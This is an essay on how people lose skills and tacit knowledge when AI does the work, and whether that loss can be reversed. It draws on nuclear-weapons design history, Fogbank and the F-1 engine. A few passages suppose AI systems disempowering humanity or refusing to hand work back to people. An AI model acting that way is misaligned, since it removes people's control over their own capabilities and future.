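# Loss of Human Skill and Tacit Knowledge When AI Does the Work, and Whether It Can Be Reversed

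## What it means for people to lose a capability

When machines take over a task, people who used to do it usually get worse at it from lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Others never learn it because a tool did the work during their training, which is called never-skilling. Both existed before artificial intelligence, but AI could spread them much further. Earlier machines mostly replaced one trade at a time, and people still designed, repaired and evaluated the machines. AI systems able to do most work would take over those jobs too.

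Whether people can regain a lost capability matters for a proposal that humanity should postpone any decision on whether AI systems ought to succeed it. If people let AI do the work while they wait and then could not take it back, they would have settled part of that question by waiting.

### Succession, and the wait before it

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the main holders of power or bearers of the future. Some philosophers think it could be a good outcome. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord speaks of humanity "or our rightful heirs" and allows that the heirs might be digital. He would count them as heirs only if they could realise one of the best futures open to humanity. Choosing a successor of very little value would be an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's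 long-term potential. He would leave the choice to later generations, but AI systems could take over before those generations choose. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI systems which disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own.

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what it values before taking steps it cannot undo. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes it as "a stable state of the world where we are safe from calamity" and where people debate the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one form of a broader aim, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In early interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he imagines ten billion people debating for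 10,000 years in one and "perhaps" a million in another. Extinction risk would first have to fall almost to zero, and people would lock in as little as possible along the way.

MacAskill pictures AI systems running the economy and doing the ordinary work during this period, while people make the moral decisions. He thinks it would be reckless to tell the systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them offer arguments and leave the judgement to people, who would at most hand it over to AI gradually, over a very long period.

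Ten thousand years is about five times as long as glassblowing has existed. A hiatus, a period in which nobody practises a capability, could therefore last longer than most trades have been practised. Under the proposal, people could still keep trades going on purpose, and MacAskill expects the people of the long reflection to be cleverer and better informed than people are now. But people can be well informed about a craft without being able to practise it, and how much they could recover depends on that difference.

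### Knowing more than anyone can tell

Glassblowing can illustrate the difference between knowing the steps of a task and being able to do it. The blower gathers molten glass on the end of a hollow pipe and blows a bubble into it, turning the pipe constantly so that the soft glass doesn't sag. When the glass stiffens, she reheats it in the furnace. The finished piece has to cool slowly in a kiln, or it cracks. Someone can learn all of this from a paragraph and still be unable to make a drinking glass.

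In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that he could ride a bicycle but could not tell how he kept his balance on it. A rider may have no idea how it works, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi's better-known phrase for this is "we can know more than we can tell," which Michael Aaron Dennis quotes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

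Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person focuses on the whole performance while relying on a background awareness of the small acts that make it up. The blower attends to the shape of the glass and relies on what her fingers are doing to the pipe. If she turned her full attention to her fingers, she would lose control of the glass. Researchers can film a skilled worker and identify some of the movements, and Polanyi granted that this may help in training. But the learner must still discover how to combine them.

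He also answered the objection that people must be able to convey their skills, since they teach them. He replied that teaching works only so far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions. Through that effort, the pupil discovers something the teacher could not have told him. As an example from intellectual work, he cited medical students, whose textbook reading about the symptoms of diseases is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside.

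The usual definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge come from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who asked whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, that is, lose them so completely that making them again would resemble inventing them. Alisa Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007) quotes both definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store and copy it without the person who holds it. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some tacit knowledge is safe once somebody writes it down, but the kind that nobody can write down needs a living practitioner.

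In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to reviewers, describes relational knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the newcomer needs to hear. Carrigan's account of Iran's uranium centrifuges gives an example. A large number of the machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves, and the engineers could not see why. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. The story comes from a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so the details should be treated with some caution. If it is right, a line in a manual telling technicians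 to wear fabric gloves would have saved the centrifuges and probably weeks of work.

Somatic knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle or a glassblower's feel for how fast to turn the pipe. Collins holds that science could in principle make it explicit. Collective knowledge belongs to a society's practice, as the rules of a language do. Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge would get there. His example of a master baker shows how the kinds mix. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how much variation in the finished loaf is acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (2013), Keith Taber's review of the book, discusses Collins's idea of the individual as an "epistemic parasite", someone who draws on knowledge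 that a society holds. On that view, one devoted glassblower cannot keep the trade alive alone.

A document could therefore capture relational know-how if its author thought to ask the right questions. It could capture somatic know-how only in a weaker sense. A physicist might write out the equations for the movement of a glassblower's wrist, but a reader who understood them all would still need to train at a furnace for a long time. For collective know-how, a document could record examples and past verdicts, but a reader would need the surrounding practice to extend them to a new case.

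Collins's claim about collective knowledge looks weaker as a claim about machines than it did in 2010. Language models have since learned a great deal of ordinary usage from text, without anyone first stating the rules. This is a problem for people who hope to take work back, because a machine can learn a practice that is still as hard to write down as before, and then no one has an explicit version to teach from.

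### The four parts of a capability

A capability is the working combination of skilled people, equipment, suppliers and organisation that makes a task possible. Dennis, writing about nuclear weapons, lists what a country needs to build one: physicists, chemists, materials specialists, enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large project. Even finished weapons need an elaborate support system that costs millions or billions of dollars a year. A capability also depends on learners, who replace skilled people as they leave.

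Suppose AI-run machines take over all glassblowing this year. People would lose different parts of the skill at different speeds. The speeds below are guesses about this hypothetical case.

| Part | In glassblowing | After the machines take over |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Blowers who can shape a piece and judge it | They lose their touch over months or years, and retire over about four decades |
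| Learners | Apprentices, and the young people who might have become apprentices | Entry stops almost at once, since no paid work awaits them |
| Equipment and suppliers | Furnaces, pipes and kilns; the makers of heat-resistant brick and clean sand | Tools keep for decades in a dry store, but suppliers without orders close or change trade |
| Organisation | The team at the furnace, its routines, and buyers who can tell good glass from bad | The team scatters when the workshop shuts; buyers' standards drift slowly |

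The stop in recruitment is easy to miss because plenty of blowers remain for years afterwards, but it determines how long people have to revive the trade. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. If training a glassblower also takes ten years, and the youngest fully trained blower is 30 when the machines arrive and retires at 65, people must decide to revive the trade within 25 years for her to train a successor. By then she is 55 and has not blown glass for 25 years. After that, she may still be alive, but it is too late for a full apprenticeship under her.

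Learners also bring skills from elsewhere. Dennis notes that almost every technically minded man in interwar America had been a radio amateur. Young physicists already knew how to solder, read a circuit diagram and find the fault in a vacuum tube. Nobody had planned this as preparation, but the weapons programme drew on it. A single lapsed trade can recruit from related trades in the same way. A revived glass workshop, for example, might start with potters, welders and furnace engineers. If AI has taken over those trades in the same decades, the workshop can't recruit such people. The history of one industry that stopped and restarted may therefore make recovery from a general handover to AI look easier than it would be.

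### Returning in principle and returning in time

Strict irreversibility means that no amount of time, money or risk would get people back to doing the work. This is hard to imagine for a single craft. Somebody once worked out how to blow glass without a teacher, and people could do so again because sand and fire will still exist. Dennis points out that the builders of the first atomic bombs had no tacit knowledge of bomb-making when they began. They acquired it during the project by drawing on the experimental physics and chemistry of the preceding decades. Strict irreversibility seems to require something much larger, such as extinction, what Ord calls an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, or AI systems that are both able and disposed to refuse to give the work back.

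The more likely danger is practical irreversibility, where people could in principle return to doing a task without AI, but returning would be too slow or too expensive when they need to do it. The test is whether the return cost, meaning the time, money and risk needed for people to do the task again without AI, exceeds the time, money and risk they can accept at that moment. Dennis describes something close to return cost when he discusses weapons programmes that lack tacit knowledge. He thinks the lack probably will not stop such a programme, but the programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

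Whether people have lost a capability depends as much on the product as on the skill. Suppose the machines that make glass fail, and reviving glassblowing would take ten years. People could wait that long for vases. But if the machines made vaccine vials and hospitals had six months' stock, glassblowing would return too late for the patients who needed them, even though the skill had declined by the same amount in both cases.

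MacAskill raises a related objection to the term "lock-in". It suggests a state that a society cannot leave, which he says misses some of the central cases, where those in power could change course but will not. Practical irreversibility falls between being unable and being unwilling to change course. People want to return and there is a way to do it, but it would take longer than the time they have. Practical irreversibility and unwillingness can reinforce each other, because when returning is slow and difficult, those in charge have a respectable reason to keep putting it off, however valuable it is to keep the option open.

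A legal right to return does not solve this. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps every 20 years. In the invented glass trade, the first renewal date would come in year 20, five years before the last good moment to start training. The second would come in year 40, five years after the last blower had retired, when legislators could still vote to end the arrangement but nobody could carry out their decision.

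### Loss from the world and loss from human hands

When a craft dies out in the ordinary way, it is lost from the world, meaning that no person or machine can do it any more. People notice because the product disappears. To get the craft back, they must reinvent the missing parts with the help of whatever objects and documents survive.

People can lose a capability that AI systems still have. A mild form of this loss is already common in laboratories. Dennis recalls that the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only where a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands". Equipment makers later built much of that skill into a machine, and users now need training on the machine instead. Human engineers designed those machines, so the know-how moved from technicians to engineers. If AI systems designed and repaired the machines instead, no person would have the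 know-how.

Collins denies that machines have knowledge, because they do not share human social life. He also argues that building a machine makes knowledge explicit only because people build machines that they can use and interpret. Accepting both points makes the practical worry worse, because a glassmaking system that no person can interpret would produce perfect goblets without leaving any explicit knowledge behind.

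A skill lost because AI does the work may be easier to recover than one lost when a craft died out. People can still observe and measure the process, and perhaps the AI can teach them. But the loss is also easier to overlook. If AI makes the glass, for example, shops stay stocked, and people may not notice that the last apprentice left long ago. Recovering the skill also requires the cooperation of the AI system that people want to take the work back from, which was never necessary with dead crafts.

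## Could nuclear weapons be uninvented? The study of designers' tacit knowledge

One of the fullest arguments that people could lose a modern technology simply by ceasing to practise it is about nuclear weapons, even though governments have spent enormous sums on keeping that craft alive. The conventional view is that the technology can't be lost. A group of prominent American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

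*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted almost unchanged in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argues that the comparison with fire rests on too simple an idea of what bomb-makers know. It accepts that the physics is public and that only a social catastrophe could destroy every copy of it. If physics were enough to build a weapon, the comparison would hold. But if building one also takes tacit knowledge, part of what a country needs exists only in people. Skills decay without practice, and they disappear when the last people who have them die without training successors. After a long enough hiatus, a country could still make nuclear weapons, but its people would have to work out again whatever the surviving drawings and manuals never contained.

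MacKenzie and Spinardi put the length of the hiatus at "say, two generations", but they did not measure how fast designers forgot their skills. Two generations is roughly the time it takes for the practitioners, and then the people they taught in person, to leave the work, so it is a reasonable guess about when the last personal link is lost. It does not show how much skill people lose in ten or thirty years.

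Recovery would also be hard to confirm. Some archaeologists have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools and believe they have recaptured the ancient skill. They can compare their tools with ancient ones, but they have only limited ways to tell whether they work the flint as their ancestors did.

### Building a bomb from someone else's description

Several physicists who started the American bomb project expected the weapon itself to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, saying that building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, guessed in 1942 that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan called for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000.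 It had taken on the extra job of purifying plutonium, but its staff had also found that many supposedly simple practical tasks were hard.

That doesn't prove much by itself, since the first people to do anything face problems that their successors can read about. A better test is whether later countries could copy what the Americans had done. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the five best-documented programmes.

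| Country | Programme began | First test | Significant contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No sign of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No sign of it |

The Soviet case comes closest to a clean test of explicit knowledge. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Nobody on the Soviet team had worked at Los Alamos. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, decided that a copy would be safer than his team's own design. He had to justify asking for 70 people for the new weapons laboratory, and he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists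 still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The stolen description saved some work, because they knew what had succeeded and could pursue fewer approaches at once. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans.

Britain had documents and also more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission. After the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them helped write a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the components and explain the principle, but they had not taken part in everything the laboratory did and often didn't know how to make the things they could describe. A 1944 plan had foreseen a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff,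 more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British also ended up changing the design they had set out to copy.

The Soviet Union helped China with nuclear engineering in general, but Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". According to American officials, Pakistan received a detailed and tested design from China and still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly remarked that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq spent heavily on foreign machines and obtained weapons-related software, yet its programme, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, had not produced a weapon by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress the programme's shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also pushed it onto a harder route.

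These histories are all consistent with the idea that documents leave out a good deal, but they are less useful for showing how much. Most of these countries had to produce their own nuclear material, which was usually a far larger job than designing the weapon, and their funding and urgency differed. British officials, for instance, had trouble getting other departments to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to conclude that designing a weapon takes any particular number of years.

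They also report evidence against their view. As far as anyone knows, the first test of every overseas programme succeeded. The Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, failed in its first tests even though its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. If know-how were strongly local, we would expect the overseas programmes to have done worse than Livermore. Part of the explanation is that Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Nuclear material was also so expensive that every programme had reason to prepare its first test very thoroughly.

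The missing knowledge may not have been tacit. The physicists may have lacked something that metallurgists and engineers already had in their textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record suggests otherwise, but their conclusion is tentative because, as they admit, the historians who compiled the record were not looking into this question.

### What the designers said about their computers

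By the late 1980s the laboratories had put decades of physics into "codes", computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. If explicit knowledge could ever replace designers, it would be through these codes. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired laboratory staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore, about unclassified aspects of how they worked.

The designers described the codes as approximations that they had to keep correcting against real tests. One called a prediction "pretty good" if the yield (the energy released) came within 25 per cent of it. Laboratories did not use a new code until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers needed judgement to decide which parts of a code to trust and whether a small change in materials or manufacture mattered. One of them had tried to put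 all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

Newcomers with a background in the relevant physics took about five years to become useful. They learned by working beside senior designers, who checked their simulation results. Approval was collective, and one Livermore designer said that maybe one in twenty proposed ideas would get a test. The factories also depended on the designers' judgement. When a part had a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether to accept the part. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers were handling 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

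The interviewees had an obvious reason to stress the role of tacit knowledge. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and admitting that the codes were good enough would have supported the case for one. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were sufficient. That is a fair answer, although all these people had learned their views of the work in the same few institutions.

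A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors can have large effects. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, and designing one may take much less judgement. The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal than about whether a country could start again with basic weapons.

### How much easier a second invention would be

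A later generation would know that nuclear weapons were possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to learning to ride a bicycle. Watching an older sister ride doesn't teach a child to do it, but it stops her from concluding after a few falls that the task is impossibly hard. The Soviet government turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme only after the American bombs of 1945. Britain's 1952 test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build the bomb. Later builders also knew from published accounts which approaches had worked, and could skip the others.

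Some of the skill would survive in related fields. Civil nuclear power employs people who handle the same materials and solve similar problems, and other military and civilian industries employ some of the other specialists needed. Computers now do calculations that once took rooms full of people. A new programme might also aim lower than the old ones, which all treated their first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could make a crude weapon if it obtained the material. He later co-wrote an analysis that gave more weight to the skills such a group would lack. Nobody is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi leave the possibility open.

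They do not estimate how many years these advantages would save. They also say there is no reason in principle to expect people to re-create tacit knowledge more easily than others first created it, which seems to conflict with so long a list of advantages. Both claims can hold if the advantages lie mostly in choosing what to attempt, because people who know which approach works still have to develop the manual skill and judgement to carry it out. Only the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs suggests a larger saving. Of the four countries known to have taken that step after the United States, three did it faster than the United States had, and the designers themselves thought tacit knowledge mattered less there.

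MacKenzie and Spinardi expect that rebuilding an arsenal after a long hiatus would still take "quite considerable" effort, even for a country with detailed records. They welcome this, because slow rebuilding gives inspectors and intelligence agencies time to notice it, which helps disarmament last. A society that wanted to take work back from AI would instead want rebuilding to be quick, since each year of delay would add to the burden of returning. If AI systems had also taken over related work, such as running power stations, that society could find no skilled people there to recruit, like the glass workshop that had no potters or welders to draw on.

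### What happened when testing stopped

The United States has stopped one central practice of weapons design, nuclear testing, though no country has let its designers die out as an experiment. Congress voted for the halt in 1992, and Los Alamos carried out the last test that September. The government then set up stockpile stewardship, a programme that pays the laboratories several billion dollars a year to keep existing weapons safe and reliable. The laboratories must certify the weapons every year, using simulation and smaller experiments instead of nuclear tests.

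MacKenzie and Spinardi feared an "accidental uninvention" under such a ban, and their fear had a precedent in the three-year pause in testing that the United States began in 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of the pause, and the remaining staff came to rely more on their computers. One of them recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons, and their confidence collapsed. Three years is a short time for skill to fade, but without tests to show them their errors, the designers had grown more confident while making a serious mistake.

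Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, gave a more optimistic reading in 2007. He argued that know-how about weapons is spread across many specialties, not just the designers, and that people in these specialties also need tacit knowledge of how to work with one another. An engineer, for instance, has to learn which of a designer's demands are negotiable. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already described judgement as communal and discussed the machinists' skill, so Sims was extending their account as much as contradicting it. If he is right, a few retirements are less dangerous than they look, but a complete stop is more dangerous, because people would have to rebuild their working relationships as well as their individual skills.

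McNamara, an anthropologist who joined Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997, writes in *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) that preparing a nuclear test could take several years and involve hundreds of people, including machinists, geologists, drillers, electricians and crane operators. No single person ever understood all of it. Each new test brought together a different mix of experts, and novices learned by taking on more responsibility within their own group.

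Sims also argued that practice continued after 1992 in a different form. In 1999 Senate testimony that McNamara quotes, John Browne, then the laboratory's director, said the work had changed from designing, testing and producing weapons to monitoring stored weapons, evaluating any problems and responding to them. Sims reported that designers and engineers on a new warhead project relearned how to negotiate a design with one another. Both developments are encouraging but inconclusive. Monitoring stored weapons gives people practice at inspection, which is a different skill from designing and testing a weapon. And if designers and engineers had to relearn how to negotiate, they had lost some of that ability within fifteen years of the last test. They regained it while people who remembered the old way of working were probably still around to help.

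### Training people who will never see a test

According to McNamara, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, early in the pause in testing, while more than 400 left. Staff joked to her that they were dinosaurs. Recruitment recovered once the stewardship money arrived. In the late 1990s, a group of weapon designers set up a two-year course for newcomers. The lectures mixed physics with stories of famous successes and embarrassing failures, and each trainee defended a thesis before senior designers. One young designer, who worked closely with two of the most respected senior people, told her, "I'm learning the lore."

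She thinks the stories mattered as much as the physics, because they gave newcomers a place in a community with a past. In her account, weapons expertise survived mainly because the government still wanted it and paid for it. She is sceptical of the laboratories' attempts to store knowledge in archives and recordings, which she thinks treat it as a commodity. Her explanation fits what happened to the physicists who used to measure the tests. Most of their work was of little use to stewardship, and recruitment fell sharply. By 2000 the average age in their division was 49, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. Another specialty in the same laboratory, under the same budget, renewed itself because it still had work to do.

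A society that has promised to give up an activity may find it awkward to let people practise it, because the training can look like a breach of the promise. In 1998 Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of the weapons' non-nuclear parts, planned a flight test of a bomb guidance system, which its managers described as an exercise to keep engineers in practice. Sandia cancelled the project after critics accused the laboratory of evading limits on new weapons.

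The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes scientists at the laboratories trying to train a new generation through simulation "to maintain devices they cannot test". The designers no longer saw new weapons through to deployment, and replacing an adhesive in an old one could frighten a team unsure the weapon would still work. They also had to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s using later physics. Several people he had interviewed at Livermore told him stewardship was boring. McNamara found hardly any boredom among the designers she met at Los Alamos, so the difference may be due to the laboratory or to whom each researcher happened to meet.

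A senior designer at Los Alamos described the remaining difficulty to her. Test experience used to show who was good, but "Now who certifies the experts, and in the future, who will certify their replacements?" The laboratories have worked on formal methods for stating how uncertain they are about each weapon, and these may well be better than instinct. But the designers who trained the new generation are the people best placed to judge whether it is as good as the old one. Sims and McNamara both worked for weapons laboratories when they wrote, and those laboratories had as much interest in showing that stewardship worked as the designers of the 1980s had in showing that it couldn't.

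### From a pause to a loss

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, the political scientist Nick Ritchie (2023) asked how a country that had disarmed could make it hard to go back. He thinks nobody can guarantee that disarmament will last, because a determined state could probably rearm whatever the time, difficulty and cost, so he treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. He describes a weapons programme as a combination of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. He also borrows Koretsky's distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped making or using a technology but the other parts are still there, and restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the parts themselves have broken up, and restarting is very difficult.

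Ritchie argues that the American programme started to decline in the 1990s without anyone deciding that it should. Interest at the top of the Pentagon faded, and officers had less reason to choose nuclear careers. Production plants closed over safety and environmental problems, and by one estimate, moving a closed plant's work elsewhere would take 12 years or more. Some critics called the decline "self-imposed structural disarmament". The government then intervened. Ritchie follows Sims and Christopher Henke in describing stewardship as repair, a constant and expensive effort to hold the programme together.

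Of the weapons skills, the ability to carry out a test has come closest to a real hiatus. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay ready to test within 24 to 36 months. Staff held exercises, assessed their readiness every year and kept a list of retirees to call on. Even so, a 2021 study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los Alamos wrote in 2016 that the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". In 2017 the department was more hopeful about a simple test, planning on six to ten months with some of the usual rules waived, but it allowed 60 months for a test to develop a new capability.

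The disagreement remains unsettled because nobody has tried a restart, and people who want more money for readiness have reason to be pessimistic. Still, this is the most telling part of the American record. The government ordered its staff to keep a particular activity restartable and paid for it, yet within three decades well-informed people doubted that it could be restarted on time.

The rest of the evidence is weaker than either side has wanted. Ritchie calls his analysis "necessarily speculative" because no established nuclear power has ever disarmed, though South Africa comes close. The American programme never went fully out of practice, apart from particular gaps such as Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the United States stopped making and later had trouble making again. Its designers were still paid and still had weapons to work on, and new people kept joining. A nuclear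 test would be the surest way to find out whether their judgement has declined. The laboratories' yearly certification of the weapons is therefore good evidence that the institution has survived, but much weaker evidence that the skill has.

It is also too early to tell, because the designers who learned by testing are only now reaching the end of their careers. One who was 30 in September 1992 turned 64 in 2026. If he spent his last working years training a 30-year-old, she would retire in about 2060, among the last of MacKenzie and Spinardi's second generation. Nobody yet knows whether she could teach a third generation the judgement that her teacher gained from watching his predictions fail.

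## Industries that stopped and had to start again

The American weapons laboratories never stopped paying their designers, so they provide little evidence about a complete stop. One of the factories that supplied them stopped and had to start again a decade later. NASA engineers revived part of a moon-rocket engine after 40 years, and British submarine builders and American reactor builders also had to resume work after long gaps. Machines had not taken over the work in any of these cases, but they are the best available evidence of what it takes to bring back a modern industry.

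### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material used in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. Its composition is classified, but outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, which sits between the weapon's two stages and helps the first set off the second. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, a plant at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 until 1989. The building then stood idle, and by 1993 the government planned to decommission it. Only a small pilot plant, once used for test batches, survived.

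In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories and factories, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again, but the production buildings were gone. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later examined what had gone wrong. Its report, *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), explains that the original makers had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

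The agency understood this from the start and planned three precautions. It would build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. The new plant, the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. The agency and the contractor disagreed about the safety rules, and at a late stage the agency insisted on stricter ones. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004.

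The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Computer models also couldn't prove that the substitute would behave identically, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests. GAO notes that the agency had warned in its own review of an earlier refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, that past success is often a poor guide to whether people can repeat it. Run-down factories had also helped to delay the W87.

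In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank had problems. The agency declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority across the laboratories and factories. It still missed its September deadline for the first refurbished warhead by a year. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. (The Washington Examiner article counts the $23 million twice by adding it to the $69 million.) The $69 million is about 2 per cent of what the agency then expected the W76 programme to cost, but it excludes the cost of the new plant.

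The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article in Los Alamos's own journal that explained the bad batches. Purification in the old process had left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure. A later step depended on that change, but nobody had known this, so nobody had recorded or controlled it. The new team reconstructed the process from historical records, but their plant removed more of the impurity and made worse Fogbank. Once they had worked this out, they added the right amount in a separate step and monitored it.

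Better records or help from retired workers would not have solved this problem. The original makers did not know that their process depended on an impurity, so they could not have taught this to their successors, even by working beside them. They had also had production failures they could not explain. Their process kept working because the materials and equipment stayed much the same, so the impurity kept arriving by accident. If the plant had stayed open, they might never have needed to know about it.

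### How much had they lost?

The agency gave a milder account. In an FAQ that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe or forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said it had met the difficulties anyone should expect when starting to produce a complicated material, and that retirements had made them worse. It called the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product."

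The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The agency admitted that it had to recreate the production line "from scratch" without most of the people who had built the first one. If starting again after 11 years is as hard as starting any new process, much of the advantage of having done it before has disappeared. But the agency still had some records, the pilot plant and old Fogbank to compare with the new, and it knew the material could be made. Without any of these, it would have needed much longer than eight years.

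GAO blamed the delay more on management than on lost knowledge. It pointed out that the plant opened a year late and the first warhead was finished a year late. On that view, a competent manager with a realistic schedule would have avoided most of the trouble. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed new warheads, also blamed poor planning. Poor planning probably explains the missed deadline, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what it took to restart production. The realistic schedule already included two years for relearning, and opening the plant earlier would only have let the team find the impurity problem sooner. The gap in production also caused some of the bad management, since the people who had last built a factory at Y-12 were long gone.

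Supporters of a new generation of warheads used Fogbank to argue that old weapons could not be refurbished forever, while opponents used its recovery to argue that they could. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes that the restart needed only "some emphasis". That understates the difficulty, but the group is right that the loss was recoverable.

The agency reported that the new material meets its design requirements, and the refurbished warheads went into service. But nobody has set one off in a nuclear test, so it is less certain that the new material matches the old. The Navy originally wanted Fogbank for its test record, which applies to the new batches only by inference. The agency soon faced a similar problem with other materials. The War Zone quotes GAO's Allison Bawden telling Congress in 2020 that future warheads would need explosives,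 some of which the agency had not made at scale since 1993.

### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. According to *Blast from the Past* (2013), 65 F-1s flew between 1967 and 1973. Production ended, NASA moved on to the Space Shuttle, and the surviving engines went into museums and storage. Around 2012, a group of young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took apart an F-1 that had been built for Apollo 11 but removed before the flight.

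The F-1 rocket engine's records were in much better condition than Fogbank's. Slashdot's *How NASA Brought the F-1 Rocket Engine Back To Life* quotes a magazine feature, according to which NASA still has every scrap of documentation from the Apollo programme, including the F-1's design documents. These weren't enough to build another engine, because the designers had worked under intense deadline pressure and without the help of computers, and workers had built each engine by hand, with its own undocumented quirks. mnewbery (2013), in *How NASA brought F-1 engine back to life*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes a senior engineer named Coates, who was struck by the complexity of the thousands of welds and said a modern manufacturer would use precision casting instead.

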